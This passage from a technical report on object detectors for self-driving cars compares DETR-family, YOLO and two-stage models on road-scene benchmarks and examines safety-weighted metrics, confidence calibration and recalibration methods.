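| Deformable DETR, best version | 50 | 46.2 | 28.8 | 61.7 |
| DINO | 36 | 50.9 | 34.6 | 64.6 |
| RT-DETR | 72 | 53.1 | 34.8 | 70.0 |

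Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) found in *TrackFlood* that RT-DETR processes its 300 queries in the same time whether the road is empty or crowded, but that the tracker that follows it still takes longer when it receives more boxes.

### Real-time transformers in 2025 and 2026

*RF-DETR* (Robinson, Robicheaux and colleagues, 2025) reports the first real-time detector to pass 60 AP on COCO. Its largest version scores 60.1 and takes 17.2 milliseconds per image on a T4 GPU. The backbone is DINOv2, a network trained on a huge collection of images and unrelated to the detector called DINO. Switching to this backbone added 2 AP to a medium-sized model.

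Users of RF-DETR can drop queries or decoder layers after training to make it run faster. Removing all the decoder layers turns it into a single-stage detector, so which family it belongs to can depend on a setting.

Extra training photographs also raise scores. RT-DETR gained 2.2 points when Zhao and colleagues pre-trained it on Objects365, a larger public collection. The largest version of *GTR* (2026), another real-time detector, scores 59.4 with that collection and 56.2 without it. The largest model in *RT-DETRv4* (2025) scores 57.0, which falls between the two. An assessor who compares these scores without checking the training data could credit a detector's design with a gain that came from extra photographs.

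Robinson and colleagues also suspect that some designers have tuned their settings to COCO. D-FINE, a detector built on RT-DETR, beats a small RT-DETR by 6 points on COCO, but by only 1 point on average across 100 other datasets.

Converting a detector to run on a car's chip can reduce its accuracy much more. When Robinson and colleagues converted D-FINE to 16-bit numbers with its developers' export code, its AP fell from 55.1 to 0.5. Changing the export code brought it back to 55.0. A detector's accuracy therefore needs to be measured after conversion.

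### Does an attention map explain a detection?

Attention weights are easy to draw over an image as a heatmap, which can look like an explanation. In the heatmaps that Carion and colleagues published, the encoder's weights seem to separate neighbouring objects, and the decoder's weights are concentrated on extremities such as heads and legs. The researchers hypothesise, but did not test, that the decoder needs only the extremities to find the class and edges because the encoder has already separated the objects.

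An attention map shows which cells supplied a query's features, but not why the detector output "pedestrian". If the map highlights the legs, the network may have used them to recognise the person, or only to place the bottom edge of the box. The six encoder layers have also mixed features from the rest of the image into each cell before the decoder uses it, so a "leg" cell may carry information about a nearby bicycle or kerb.

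The attention weights also don't include the vectors they multiply. A cell with a weight of 0.05 and large values in v can affect the result more than a cell with a weight of 0.3 and small values. DETR's decoder also produces 48 attention maps for every box, one for each of the eight heads in each of its six layers, not counting the attention between queries.

Changing the image is a better test. If an engineer covers the legs with road texture and the score stays at 0.9, the detection did not depend on the legs, even if the attention map highlights them. If the score drops sharply, the legs probably mattered, though the patch itself may have caused the drop. After a crash, an attention map could still help investigators decide what to test. It might show, for example, that a "pedestrian" query took most of its features from a poster.

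### Queries in three dimensions

DETR predicts boxes in the image, but a planner needs positions on the road. DETR3D (2021) gives each query a point in the space around the car. It uses each camera's known position and angle to calculate where that point would appear in every image, collects the features there and refines the 3D box over several layers. It trains with Hungarian matching and needs no non-maximum suppression.

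This calculation depends on the cameras being positioned and angled as the software expects. If a knock turns one by half a degree, the detector takes the features for a point 50 metres away from 44 centimetres to the side, which is most of a pedestrian's width, and its confidence score may not reflect the error.

BEVFormer (2022) instead places a query on every cell of a ground grid like the one PointPillars builds from laser points. Each query samples the camera images at several heights above its cell. It also uses the grid from the previous frame, which helps the model estimate objects' speed and detect objects that have just disappeared behind others. A head based on Deformable DETR then finds the objects on the grid.

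End-to-end driving models also use queries for forecasting and planning. UniAD (2023) keeps a query for each tracked object from frame to frame and passes it to the module that forecasts movement. A query for the car itself exchanges information with the others and then goes to the planner. An object's query can hold more information than a box, such as signs that a pedestrian is about to turn, but it is a list of numbers without a fixed meaning. In Tempe, investigators could find the rule that erased the pedestrian's history, but they would have had a much harder time finding the same fault in such a list.

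### What manufacturers have disclosed

There is little public information about which of these designs run in cars on the road. At a presentation in August 2021, Tesla's engineers described a transformer that combines eight camera images into a view from above, with a query for each position in the output. BEVFormer, which appeared the following year, is similar. Tesla's cars may use a different design now.

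Sali and colleagues add some details about Tesla's hardware, such as front cameras with ranges of 60, 150 and 250 metres. They also mention a Tesla patent for running detection only on selected regions of an image, but companies patent many methods they never use.

Waymo has published more, including the STELLAR paper and an outline of its driving software, but readers can't tell from a research paper which version a company's taxis run.

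In their review, Sali and colleagues call YOLO a likely choice for commercial cars because it is fast and accurate, but they also call Faster R-CNN likely. Neither guess is based on a manufacturer's statement. According to the review, some companies don't even disclose their hardware, so an outside assessor has to ask the manufacturer for details such as the number of queries.

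## Comparing accuracy fairly on road scenes

A detector's score on everyday photographs is a poor guide to its rank on road scenes. *A Comprehensive Study of Real-Time Object Detection Networks Across Multiple Domains* (Arani, Gowda and colleagues, 2022) compares eight detectors trained with the same backbone and nearly the same settings. On COCO's everyday photographs, DETR beat ThunderNet, a lightweight two-stage detector, 29.6 mAP to 27.3. On BDD100K, a large set of images filmed from cars, ThunderNet beat DETR 21.5 to 13.8. Engineers therefore need to compare candidates on road images, and details of the comparison procedure can determine which one scores highest.

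### Setting up the test

1. Split the images by scene, so that frames of the same street corner never appear in both the training set and the test set.
2. Train every detector at the same image size and with the same training budget, and spend the same effort on tuning each one.
3. Use separate validation images to choose the best checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved during training.
4. Score all the boxes with the same evaluator and the same low confidence cut-off.
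5. Measure running time on the same chip.
6. Train each detector several times with different random seeds, which change the order of the images and any randomly set starting weights.

The choice of evaluation software can shift a score by about a point. In *Shortcut Learning in a Public Grape Disease Dataset* (2026), the same YOLO11 weights scored 84.5 in Ultralytics' evaluator and 83.6 in pycocotools, the usual software for COCO scores.

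The confidence cut-off can matter much more. When Arani and colleagues raised it from 0.01 to 0.4, the mAP of FCOS, a single-stage detector without anchors, fell from 36.5 to 29.2, because the higher cut-off also discards correct boxes. The same change made an older YOLO 71% faster, so accuracy and speed figures should come from the same cut-off.

Training every detector with the same settings can be unfair. Arani and colleagues trained every detector at a single image size, although YOLO and DETR were originally trained at several. Giving each detector the same amount of tuning lets it use settings that suit it, but this takes many more training runs.

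### How big a gap has to be

Two runs of the same detector rarely give the same score. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports an mAP of 51.46 ± 0.82 over five runs on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes. *Order Matters* (2026) reports standard deviations of only 0.06 to 0.15 for four detectors, each run three times on COCO. COCO has more than 20 times as many training images, which may explain some of the difference.

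If σ is the standard deviation between runs and each detector has n runs, the standard error of the difference between their average scores is

σ √(2/n)

A common rule is to trust a difference only if it is at least twice its standard error. *Variable-Granularity Tokenization for High-Resolution Object Detection* (2026) applies this rule to drone images. With σ = 0.0935 and three runs each, the smallest difference worth claiming is 0.15 AP. With the Cityscapes σ of 0.82, it would be 1.3 AP.

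Repeating training with different seeds only accounts for luck in training. A detector can also score well because the test images happen to suit it. *RipBench* (2026), a benchmark for spotting rip currents in videos, checks for this with a paired bootstrap. It draws 1,000 random samples of the test videos, allowing repeats, and scores both models on each sample. It claims a difference only if the interval for the difference in scores excludes zero. Both models are scored on the same videos so that a hard sample lowers both scores, not just one.

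### Five detectors on BDD100K

Bernotas followed much of this procedure in a Leiden University thesis from August 2026. The thesis took five detectors with public COCO weights and trained them for up to 100 passes on 60,000 BDD100K images, resized to 640 × 640 pixels. It used another 10,000 images to choose checkpoints and 10,000 more for the final test. All the detectors were scored with the same evaluator, with precision and recall measured at a confidence threshold of 0.25 and a minimum IoU of 0.5.

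| | mAP | Precision | Recall | AP, small objects | mAP, night | AP, occluded objects | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | 29.9 | 0.51 | 0.81 | 12.8 | 26.8 | 19.4 | 9.6 |
| YOLOv12s | 28.7 | 0.76 | 0.67 | 10.4 | 27.0 | 18.3 | 5.8 |
| YOLOv8s | 28.5 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 10.3 | 26.9 | 18.2 | 3.5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 19.5 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 5.3 | 18.6 | 11.1 | 7.6 |
| RetinaNet | 10.5 | 0.18 | 0.55 | 1.6 | 9.8 | 4.2 | 6.7 |

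RT-DETR-L and YOLOv12s have similar mAP, but they make different trade-offs at a score threshold of 0.25. An average test image contains about 19 objects. RT-DETR-L finds 15 and adds about 14 wrong boxes, while YOLOv12s finds 12 and adds about four. This doesn't prove that RT-DETR-L is better at finding objects, because a score of 0.25 may mean something different for each detector.

All five detectors did badly on small objects, which cover less than 32 × 32 pixels in the original image. Resizing a 1,280 × 720 frame to 640 pixels wide leaves such an object with a quarter of its pixels, so the test may understate how well they would do at full resolution.

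RT-DETR-L led YOLOv12s by 1.9 points in daytime scenes but trailed it by 0.2 points at night. About 3,900 of the test images show night scenes, enough to take the night result seriously. RetinaNet scored higher in fog than overall, but only 13 test images show fog, which is too few for a reliable comparison.

The slowest detector took 6 milliseconds longer per image than the fastest, and a car at 45 mph travels 12 centimetres in that time. Bernotas measured this on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre chip, so the gap could be much larger on a chip in a car.

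mAP also weights all ten classes equally, although the test images contain 102,506 cars and 15 trains. Every detector scored below 1 AP on trains. Without that class, RT-DETR-L would have 33.2 mAP instead of 29.9.

### What else could explain the ranking

Bernotas describes the results as a comparison of practical public configurations, not of architectures alone. Several things differed besides the architecture.

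| | Training software | Images per training step | Best pass | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-DETR-L | Ultralytics | 8 | 100 | 110 |
| YOLOv12s | Ultralytics | 16 | 93 | 17 |
| YOLOv8s | Ultralytics | 32 | 85 | 13 |
| Faster R-CNN | TorchVision | 24 | 14 | 30 |
| RetinaNet | TorchVision | 16 | 83 | 23 |

All five detectors were allowed the same number of training passes, but RT-DETR-L used almost nine times as many GPU hours as YOLOv8s and updated its weights four times as often per pass. It is also a bigger model, with a weights file about three times the size of those for YOLOv8s and YOLOv12s (the "s" stands for small). On COCO, the larger YOLOv8-L came within 0.2 points of RT-DETR, so a larger YOLO might well have closed the gap here.

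The training schedule cut Faster R-CNN's learning rate to a tenth after every 30 passes through the training data, and the model peaked early, before the first cut. Detectors often improve noticeably after such a cut, so an earlier one would probably have produced a better Faster R-CNN. The nine-point gap to the YOLO models is therefore weak evidence against two-stage detection.

RetinaNet's result seems to be even weaker evidence about its design, because something probably went wrong in its training. It scored 0.1 AP on riders and 1.2 on bicycles, although its starting weights came from COCO, which includes bicycles. YOLOv8s, also a single-stage detector, scored 21.5 on riders.

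The backbones differed too. In the tests by Arani and colleagues, changing only the backbone moved FCOS from 25.4 to 38.0 mAP on COCO. Keeping one backbone and changing the rest of the detector moved the score over a similar range, from 22.2 to 36.5.

Finally, Bernotas trained each detector only once, so small differences in accuracy may be due to chance. If BDD100K results vary between runs as much as those on Cityscapes, the smallest meaningful difference is 2.3 points. If they vary as little as those on COCO, it is 0.4 points. RT-DETR-L's lead of 1.2 points over YOLOv12s falls between these thresholds, so it could be due to chance. The gap of 0.2 points between the two YOLO models is below both thresholds.

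### Does the ranking change with size and light?

Karbouj and colleagues recommend Faster R-CNN over YOLOv5 for poor light and for small or distant objects. They trained both detectors on equal numbers of real and computer-generated road images and tested them on 500 real ones. YOLOv5 had higher recall at every training set size, with 57.2% against Faster R-CNN's 42.3% at the largest. Their claim that Faster R-CNN has 15% higher recall for distant objects appears only in their recommendations, without test results to support it.

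The study's evidence on poor light comes from a single night photograph. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, Faster R-CNN drew seven pedestrian boxes and YOLOv5 drew two. At 0.5, they drew nine and six. The gap also shrank on a crowded street by day, where Faster R-CNN drew eight boxes and YOLOv5 drew none at 0.8, but they drew nine and six at 0.5.

Much of the apparent advantage therefore comes from Faster R-CNN's higher confidence scores, not from YOLOv5 missing people. High scores can also be wrong. In another photograph, Faster R-CNN assigned 89% confidence to a pedestrian who wasn't there.

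Rasch and Pai (2026) make a stronger comparison across all three families in *MicroVision*. They collected 8,706 images in Gothenburg, Sweden, filmed while walking or riding a bicycle or e-scooter, and split them by scene. They trained large versions of YOLO11, Faster R-CNN and RF-DETR for 100 passes each, with 32 images per training step and an image size of about 1,280 pixels.

| | All objects | Small | Large | Small pedestrians | Large pedestrians |
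|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RF-DETR | 72.6 | 34.6 | 89.0 | 43.8 | 86.9 |
| YOLO11 | 68.7 | 34.2 | 82.8 | 44.2 | 76.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 58.0 | 16.7 | 75.0 | 27.9 | 72.6 |

Here the transformer detector did much better on large objects and about equally well on small ones. In the Leiden test, RT-DETR-L led on small objects but trailed YOLOv8s on large ones (52.4 to 54.6). The two studies define the sizes differently, but neither supports a rule that transformers are better or worse at small objects.

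Faster R-CNN came well behind the newer models in both studies, even though Rasch and Pai gave it a larger backbone. An engineer choosing among ready-made detectors has good reason to prefer the newer ones. The studies can't show whether the two-stage design caused the gap, because the newer models also have newer training recipes and starting weights.

The Gothenburg comparison has its own confounds. RF-DETR has about 135 million parameters and YOLO11 has 57 million. Each detector also came with its own training software, and Rasch and Pai report no repeated runs. Most of the images show daytime scenes in good weather, so the study can't settle the question about light.

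Some of the low score for small objects also reflects uncertainty about where their edges are. When three people labelled the same 258 images, their matching boxes for small objects had an average IoU of 0.87. mAP includes IoU thresholds of 0.90 and 0.95, which many of these boxes would fail.

### Why mAP is a poor measure of safety

Even a fair comparison by mAP does not show how dangerous each error is, because a pedestrian missed at five metres counts the same as one missed at 100 metres.

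Accuracy scores can also depend mostly on distant objects. In the Gothenburg images, 67% of the objects are small and 8% are large, so a detector can raise its score more by detecting more people far away than by detecting every person nearby.

Scoring detectors separately by object size helps a little, because a large pedestrian box usually means a nearby person. So RF-DETR's ten-point lead on large pedestrians may matter more for safety than its tie with YOLO11 on small ones. But the lead could come from drawing tighter boxes rather than missing fewer people, and box size doesn't show whether a person is in the car's path.

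### Weighting misses by danger

Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues (2020), in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems*, start from two ordinary measures:

accuracy = 1 − (misses + false positives) / real objects

fit = average IoU of the matched boxes

The basic score is the average of the two. They then adjust it for distance, collision relevance and time.

**Distance.** Each matched box gets a value x between 0 and 1 for how well it covers the object, and a value y for distance, from 0 at the car to 1 at the edge of the test range. The metric multiplies the box's IoU by

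½ [1 + x − (1 − x)(1 − y)]

A perfect box has x = 1, and its IoU is not reduced at any distance. For a box with x = 0.5, the IoU is reduced by half right beside the car but by only a quarter at the edge of the range.

**Collision relevance.** The metric predicts how the car and every real object will move for 1.1 times as long as the car needs to brake to a stop. At 50 km/h with braking of 8 m/s², that is 1.9 seconds. On a slippery road that allows only 4 m/s², it is 3.8 seconds, so more objects become relevant.

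A missed object is critical if it would come closer to the car than a safe distance, which depends on the speeds and directions of both. The metric then estimates the speed of impact and assigns a factor: 0.9 for almost no effect, 0.75 for a risk of minor injury, 0.5 for serious injury and 0 for probable death. It multiplies each frame's score by the lowest factor in that frame.

The last factor, time, depends on how long the detector takes to find objects after they enter the critical area. It is 1 for delays of up to 0.1 seconds and falls to 0 when the delay reaches the car's braking time.

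Volk and colleagues illustrate the metric with a KITTI street scene in which they raised the speeds to create a possible collision. The detector found five of the nine objects and drew no false boxes, giving 100% precision and 56% recall. One of the missed objects was a cyclist on a collision course, so the safety score was 0.

They also scored YOLOv3 and Faster R-CNN on complete KITTI recordings and three simulated scenarios.

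| | YOLOv3: mAP | YOLOv3: safety | Faster R-CNN: mAP | Faster R-CNN: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI recordings | 51 | 0.48 | 64 | 0.46 |
| Simulated motorway | 21 | 0.14 | 9 | 0.11 |
| Simulated crossing | 35 | 0.20 | 12 | 0.14 |
| Simulated country road | 60 | 0.78 | 30 | 0.52 |

On KITTI, Faster R-CNN scores 13 points higher than YOLOv3 in mAP but 0.02 lower on the safety score. Volk and colleagues conclude that Faster R-CNN missed objects on a collision course or placed their boxes badly. Their precision and recall figures suggest a simpler explanation. Faster R-CNN finds more objects but also draws more false boxes, so the figures imply an accuracy of about 0.20, against 0.18 for YOLOv3, and most of its lead is gone before any weighting for danger. Without repeated runs, the 0.02 difference in safety score is also too small to show that YOLOv3 is safer.

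The metric depends on many hand-set numbers, such as the factor of 0.5 for serious injury. Its scale labels any score between 0.4 and 0.6 "good", which includes both KITTI results. It gives a frame a score of 0 if the detector misses a cyclist on a collision course, even if a tracker would have filled in the missing detection. It also needs the position and speed of every object, so it can't be used to rescore a test set that has only boxes drawn on photographs.

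### Two detectors with the same recall

Suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h with ten objects in view. Two detectors each find nine of them, with no false boxes and an average IoU of 0.8. Detector A misses a cyclist 70 metres away who is riding off down a side street, while detector B misses one who has stopped in the car's lane 20 metres ahead.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.9 | 0.9 |
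| Precision | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Basic score | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Collision factor | 1 | 0 |
| Safety score | 0.85 | 0 |

For simplicity, the table leaves out the adjustments for distance and time. Both detectors missed the same class of object, so recall for each class would not show the difference.

A score of 0 doesn't show how much a delay matters. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead proposes measuring physical quantities, namely the speed a car loses to falsely detected objects and the hardest braking that a missed object makes necessary. For a stationary object at distance d, a car at speed v must brake at v²/(2d) to stop in time.

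If Detector B finds the cyclist immediately, the car needs to brake at 4.8 m/s². If the detector takes half a second, the car has 13 metres left and needs 7.4 m/s², close to its limit of 8 m/s². After a full second, the car has 6 metres left and would need 15.8 m/s², so even with full braking it would hit the cyclist at about 35 km/h.

Other recent metrics cover more of the driving task. *EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, because a lane detection error can change which objects seem dangerous. *EPSM* also notes that the metric can't guarantee a safe vehicle.

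A safety metric should also predict crashes, but Volk and colleagues did not test whether theirs does. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) describes a metric, USC, that measures how fully a predicted box covers the real object as seen from the car and from above. The paper compares USC scores with collision rates in closed-loop simulation, where the simulated car acts on the detector's output, so detection errors can cause crashes.

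## Choosing a confidence threshold and checking the scores

A benchmark evaluates a detector over many confidence thresholds, but a car runs only with those its engineers chose. The engineers can't copy a threshold such as 0.5 from another detector, because the same score can mean different things in different detectors.

### What a score of 0.7 means

Suppose a blurred shape at the roadside turns out to be a pedestrian in 90% of similar images. The ordinary classification loss is lowest on average when the network scores the shape 0.90. Focal loss with γ = 2 is lowest at a score of about 0.69, ignoring the weight α. The original DETR gives "no object" a tenth of the normal weight, so its loss is lowest at 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.99. At a threshold of 0.7, the detector trained with focal loss drops the pedestrian and the other two keep it, although all three scores reflect the same 90%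 probability.

Label assignment also changes the scores. PV-RCNN's confidence score measures how well the box fits, so even an unmistakable car gets a low score if its box fits poorly. YOLO26's one-to-one head is trained to give a high score to only one of the cells on an object, so switching to or from that head may require a new threshold.

Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues compared five detectors on COCO photographs in *On Calibration of Object Detectors*. The two-stage detector RS R-CNN had the worst calibration of the five at a confidence threshold of 0.3, which calibration researchers commonly use, but the best at 0.7.

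### A reliability table

Detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) sorts boxes into bins by score and compares each bin's average score with its precision:

D-ECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) × |s_j − precision_j|

Here n_j is the number of boxes in bin j, n is the total number of boxes and s_j is the bin's average score. Localisation-aware calibration error (LaECE) also takes the fit of the boxes into account. For each class it computes

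LaECE = Σ_j (n_j / n) × |s_j − precision_j × IoU_j|

where IoU_j is the average IoU of the correct boxes in the bin, and then averages over the classes.

Suppose a detector outputs 100 pedestrian boxes with scores above 0.3, in images that contain 80 real pedestrians.

| Score | Boxes | Average score | Correct | Precision | Gap | IoU of correct boxes | Precision × IoU | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
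| 0.3–0.5 | 40 | 0.40 | 12 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| 0.5–0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 11 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 0.7–0.9 | 20 | 0.80 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 20 | 0.95 | 19 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.19 |

The D-ECE is 0.4 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.07, or 7%. The LaECE is 19%. The scores are fairly good estimates of whether a pedestrian is there, but much too high as estimates of how well the box fits.

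With so few boxes, the gaps may be due to chance. In a bin of 20, one more correct box raises the precision by 0.05. An assessor therefore needs hundreds of boxes per bin before drawing firm conclusions from a gap of that size.

Kuzucu and colleagues drop the minimum IoU in a version they call LaECE₀. It compares the score with the average IoU of all the boxes in the bin, counting a box that matches no object as zero. A box with an IoU of 0.48 should then score 0.48, whereas under ordinary LaECE it should score 0.

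### Metrics that favour extreme thresholds

The same 100 boxes show what happens when an engineer picks the threshold with the best calibration error.

| Threshold | Boxes kept | Recall | D-ECE | LRP error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 100 | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.63 |
| 0.7 | 40 | 0.41 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 0.24 | 0.00 | 0.81 |

At a confidence threshold of 0.9, the calibration is perfect, but the detector misses three-quarters of the pedestrians. D-ECE doesn't reflect these misses because it is calculated only from the boxes that pass the threshold.

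AP has the opposite bias. It ranks boxes by score, so low-scoring boxes come last and can't lower the precision already reached at lower recalls. If even one of the 40 lowest-scoring boxes is correct, keeping them all extends the precision-recall curve and raises AP, however many of the others are false detections.

Kuzucu and colleagues set thresholds with localisation-recall-precision error (LRP) instead:

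LRP = (ghosts + misses + Σ localisation errors) / (ghosts + misses + correct boxes)

In the table, the localisation error of each correct box is 1 − IoU. LRP is lowest at a confidence threshold of 0.5 here because it penalises both false detections and missed objects. But it weights them equally, which is hard to defend when a false detection means a needless slowdown and a missed object may mean a collision.

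Park and colleagues found the same pattern when they raised the confidence threshold of the transformer detector Cal-DETR from 0 to 1. AP was best near 0, and D-ECE was best near 1.

### One calibrated query per object

Park and colleagues, who work at MIT, also calculated which scores DETR's training rewards when the truth about an object is uncertain. Suppose annotators would label a distant figure as a pedestrian 70% of the time and as a cyclist 30% of the time. The class loss of the query matched to that figure is, on average,

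−0.7 log p(pedestrian) − 0.3 log p(cyclist)

which is lowest when the scores are exactly 0.7 and 0.3. An unmatched query has its lowest loss when it puts all its probability on "no object". The best arrangement is therefore one query with a calibrated score for each object, while all the others keep their scores near zero. Park and colleagues call this the specialist strategy.

A query can't always tell whether it will be the one matched. If that happens with probability P, its best total score for real classes is

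P / (P + w(1 − P))

where w is the weight of "no object", 0.1 in DETR. A backup query with a 1% chance of a match should score 0.09, and a query with an even chance should score 0.91. Park and colleagues describe this as hedging, because the score stays below 1. But 0.91 is also far above the query's actual chance of a match, so the low weight on "no object" makes uncertain queries overconfident.

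The basic proof covers an image with a single object, and it extends to several objects if they don't compete for the same queries. Park and colleagues expect the division of roles to become less clear when similar objects overlap, but they support this only with example images.

The theory was tested on four transformer detectors trained on COCO: UP-DETR, Deformable DETR, Cal-DETR and DINO. On 4,000 test photographs, the scores of unmatched queries clustered near zero, while those of matched queries covered the whole range. Many unmatched queries still produced accurate boxes. The proposed explanation is that any query might be matched during training, and a bad box would then be penalized. Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 showed similar patterns, although neither trains with Hungarian matching, so the score plots alone can't prove that the matching is the cause.

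DETR can give a box a low score because the object is doubtful or because the box is a backup on an obvious object. Park and colleagues warn that a car relying on a backup's score could misjudge the danger to a real pedestrian. Another query should normally report the same pedestrian with a high score, so the risk is greatest when later software treats each box separately or averages overlapping boxes.

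### Measuring the error per object

Because a per-box average mixes these two kinds of query, Park and colleagues propose object-level calibration error (OCE). For each real object, it takes every remaining box that overlaps the object by at least a set IoU and averages their class probabilities. It then computes

OCE = (1/N) Σ_objects Σ_c [y(c) − p̄(c)]²

where N is the number of real objects, y(c) is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, and p̄(c) is the averaged probability. An object with no box gets an error of 1. The published score adds the results for minimum IoUs of 0.5 and 0.75.

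Suppose a pedestrian has one box, which scores 0.9 for the pedestrian class and zero for every other class. The error is (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01. If the threshold also lets through a backup box that scores 0.1, the average score falls to 0.5 and the error rises to 0.25. If the threshold removes both boxes, the error is 1.

With this measure, the best threshold was about 0.3 for Cal-DETR and about 0.5 for UP-DETR. To check that OCE measures calibration, Park and colleagues compared it with D-ECE on matched boxes only, using the four transformers, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. The correlations, each based on only six detectors, were 0.79 on COCO, 0.97 on Cityscapes and 0.99 on a version of Cityscapes with artificial fog.

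OCE adds up errors only over real objects, so it doesn't penalize a detector for reporting an object where the road is empty. That is a serious weakness for driving, and an engineer who chooses a threshold by OCE still has to count the false alarms separately.

The division between queries can also help flag unreliable images. Park and colleagues subtract a multiple of the average score of the rejected boxes from the average score of the accepted ones. On COCO, the difference had a correlation of 0.59 to 0.66 with each image's AP, compared with 0.46 to 0.54 for the average score of boxes above 0.3. The correlation was only 0.28 to 0.35 on the foggy street scenes, where a car would most need the warning.

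### Are transformers better calibrated?

Published comparisons conflict on which detectors are best calibrated. *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) reports that detectors that avoid post-processing, such as DETR, give better calibrated probabilities. *Multiclass Confidence and Localization Calibration for Object Detection* (2023) finds that Deformable DETR starts out better calibrated than FCOS, a convolutional detector. But *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026), which tests detectors for driving, finds that YOLO models have consistently low calibration error in clear and bad weather, and that DETR has the largest error.

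Kuzucu and colleagues' results suggest why. They measured LaECE₀ on COCO, in per cent, for detectors with the same type of backbone. Isotonic regression, in the last column, corrects scores after training.

| Detector | Family | As trained | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deformable DETR | Transformer | 12.7 | 7.7 |
| DINO | Transformer | 13.6 | 8.9 |
| UP-DETR | Transformer | 34.4 | 8.2 |
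| GFL | Single-stage | 13.7 | 8.3 |
| ATSS | Single-stage | 19.1 | 8.5 |
| RS R-CNN | Two-stage | 19.7 | 8.1 |
| Faster R-CNN | Two-stage | 27.0 | 8.6 |

The best and worst calibrated detectors in the table are both transformers. UP-DETR keeps the original DETR's low weight on the "no object" class, whereas Deformable DETR and DINO use focal loss, so the loss may explain much of the difference. After correction, all seven detectors are within 1.2 points of each other. An assessor can infer little about a detector's calibration from its family and therefore has to measure the model itself.

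### Correcting the scores after training

Recalibration learns a function that converts the detector's score to a corrected one, using annotated images held out from training. Platt scaling first converts the score p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), then multiplies by a number a, adds a number b, and converts the result back. Suppose boxes that score 0.9 are right 75% of the time, and boxes that score 0.5 are right 30% of the time. Setting a = 0.89 and b = −0.85 corrects both scores. Temperature scaling, a simpler method, only multiplies the log-odds, which are 0 for a score of 0.5, so it can't correct that score to 0.3.

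Isotonic regression can fit any curve that never falls as the score rises. It is more flexible than Platt scaling but needs more boxes. Neither method finds new objects, and because both keep the boxes within each class in nearly the same order, AP hardly changes.

Other methods change the training itself. In tests by Kuzucu and colleagues, for instance, *Cal-DETR* lowered Deformable DETR's D-ECE on COCO from 12.8 to 8.7, while Platt scaling lowered it to 0.9 without retraining. *Cal-DETR* (2023) reports a similar improvement over Deformable DETR in familiar conditions, 4.4 points, but only 1.9 points in shifted ones.

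Ordinary training choices can affect calibration as much as a special calibration method. With the short training that earlier papers used on Cityscapes, Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 13.8 and Cal-DETR had 8.4. When Kuzucu and colleagues trained both for longer on larger images, Deformable DETR's D-ECE fell to 2.9, below Cal-DETR's 4.0. Soft labels, which spread the probability over several classes when the right label is uncertain, may also help. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (2026) reports that RT-DETR became better calibrated after fine-tuning on them.

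Recalibration only works well if the images used to fit it resemble those the car will see. On COCO, an isotonic curve fitted on COCO images lowered the D-ECE to 1.3, but one fitted on Objects365 raised it to 14.2. On Cityscapes, isotonic regression lowered Deformable DETR's LaECE₀ from 20.3 to 9.0. The same curves also helped in artificial fog (18.5 to 10.0), but helped less on images with blur, noise and similar damage (21.4 to 16.4). *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that recalibrating for a new domain is difficult without labelled images from it.

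### Adjusting for unfamiliar queries

*Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) is designed to correct the scores of query-based 3D detectors in new conditions without new labels. The method collects the final query vectors, each 256 numbers long, of correctly detected objects in the training data. For each class, it then learns how densely these vectors fill different regions of the vector space. A new query in a sparse region suggests an unfamiliar object. The method either combines this density with the score before applying isotonic regression, or uses it to adjust the parameters of Platt or temperature scaling.

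The researchers tested a camera detector and a LiDAR detector on nuScenes, first on clean data and then on data with ten kinds of simulated damage, each at three strengths. The table gives the detection expected calibration error (D-ECE) in per cent, averaged over thresholds from 0.05 to 0.60.

| Correction | Camera, clean | Camera, damaged | LiDAR, clean | LiDAR, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
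| One isotonic curve for all classes | 7.5 | 12.0 | 9.9 | 15.7 |
| One isotonic curve per class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| Per class, with density | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

Most of the improvement comes from treating each class separately, and density adds at most 0.2 points. Density helped more when Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated the camera detector in Boston and tested it in Singapore, where using density lowered the error from 5.1 to 3.6.

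The density calculation took 9 milliseconds for 300 queries on an A100, a data-centre chip. A simpler version took 0.6 milliseconds but barely reduced the error on the damaged camera images, from 7.45 without density to 7.43. For many cars, fitting a curve per class may be a better use of an engineer's time than adding the density calculation.

### A margin that covers the true box

A calibrated score estimates whether an object is there, but a planner also needs to know how far the box might be off. Conformal prediction calculates a margin from errors on held-out images:

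1. Match the detector's boxes to the true boxes.
2. For one side of the box, list the n distances between the predicted and the true position, from smallest to largest.
3. Choose an error rate α and take the distance at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Add that distance as a margin on both sides of every new prediction for that side.

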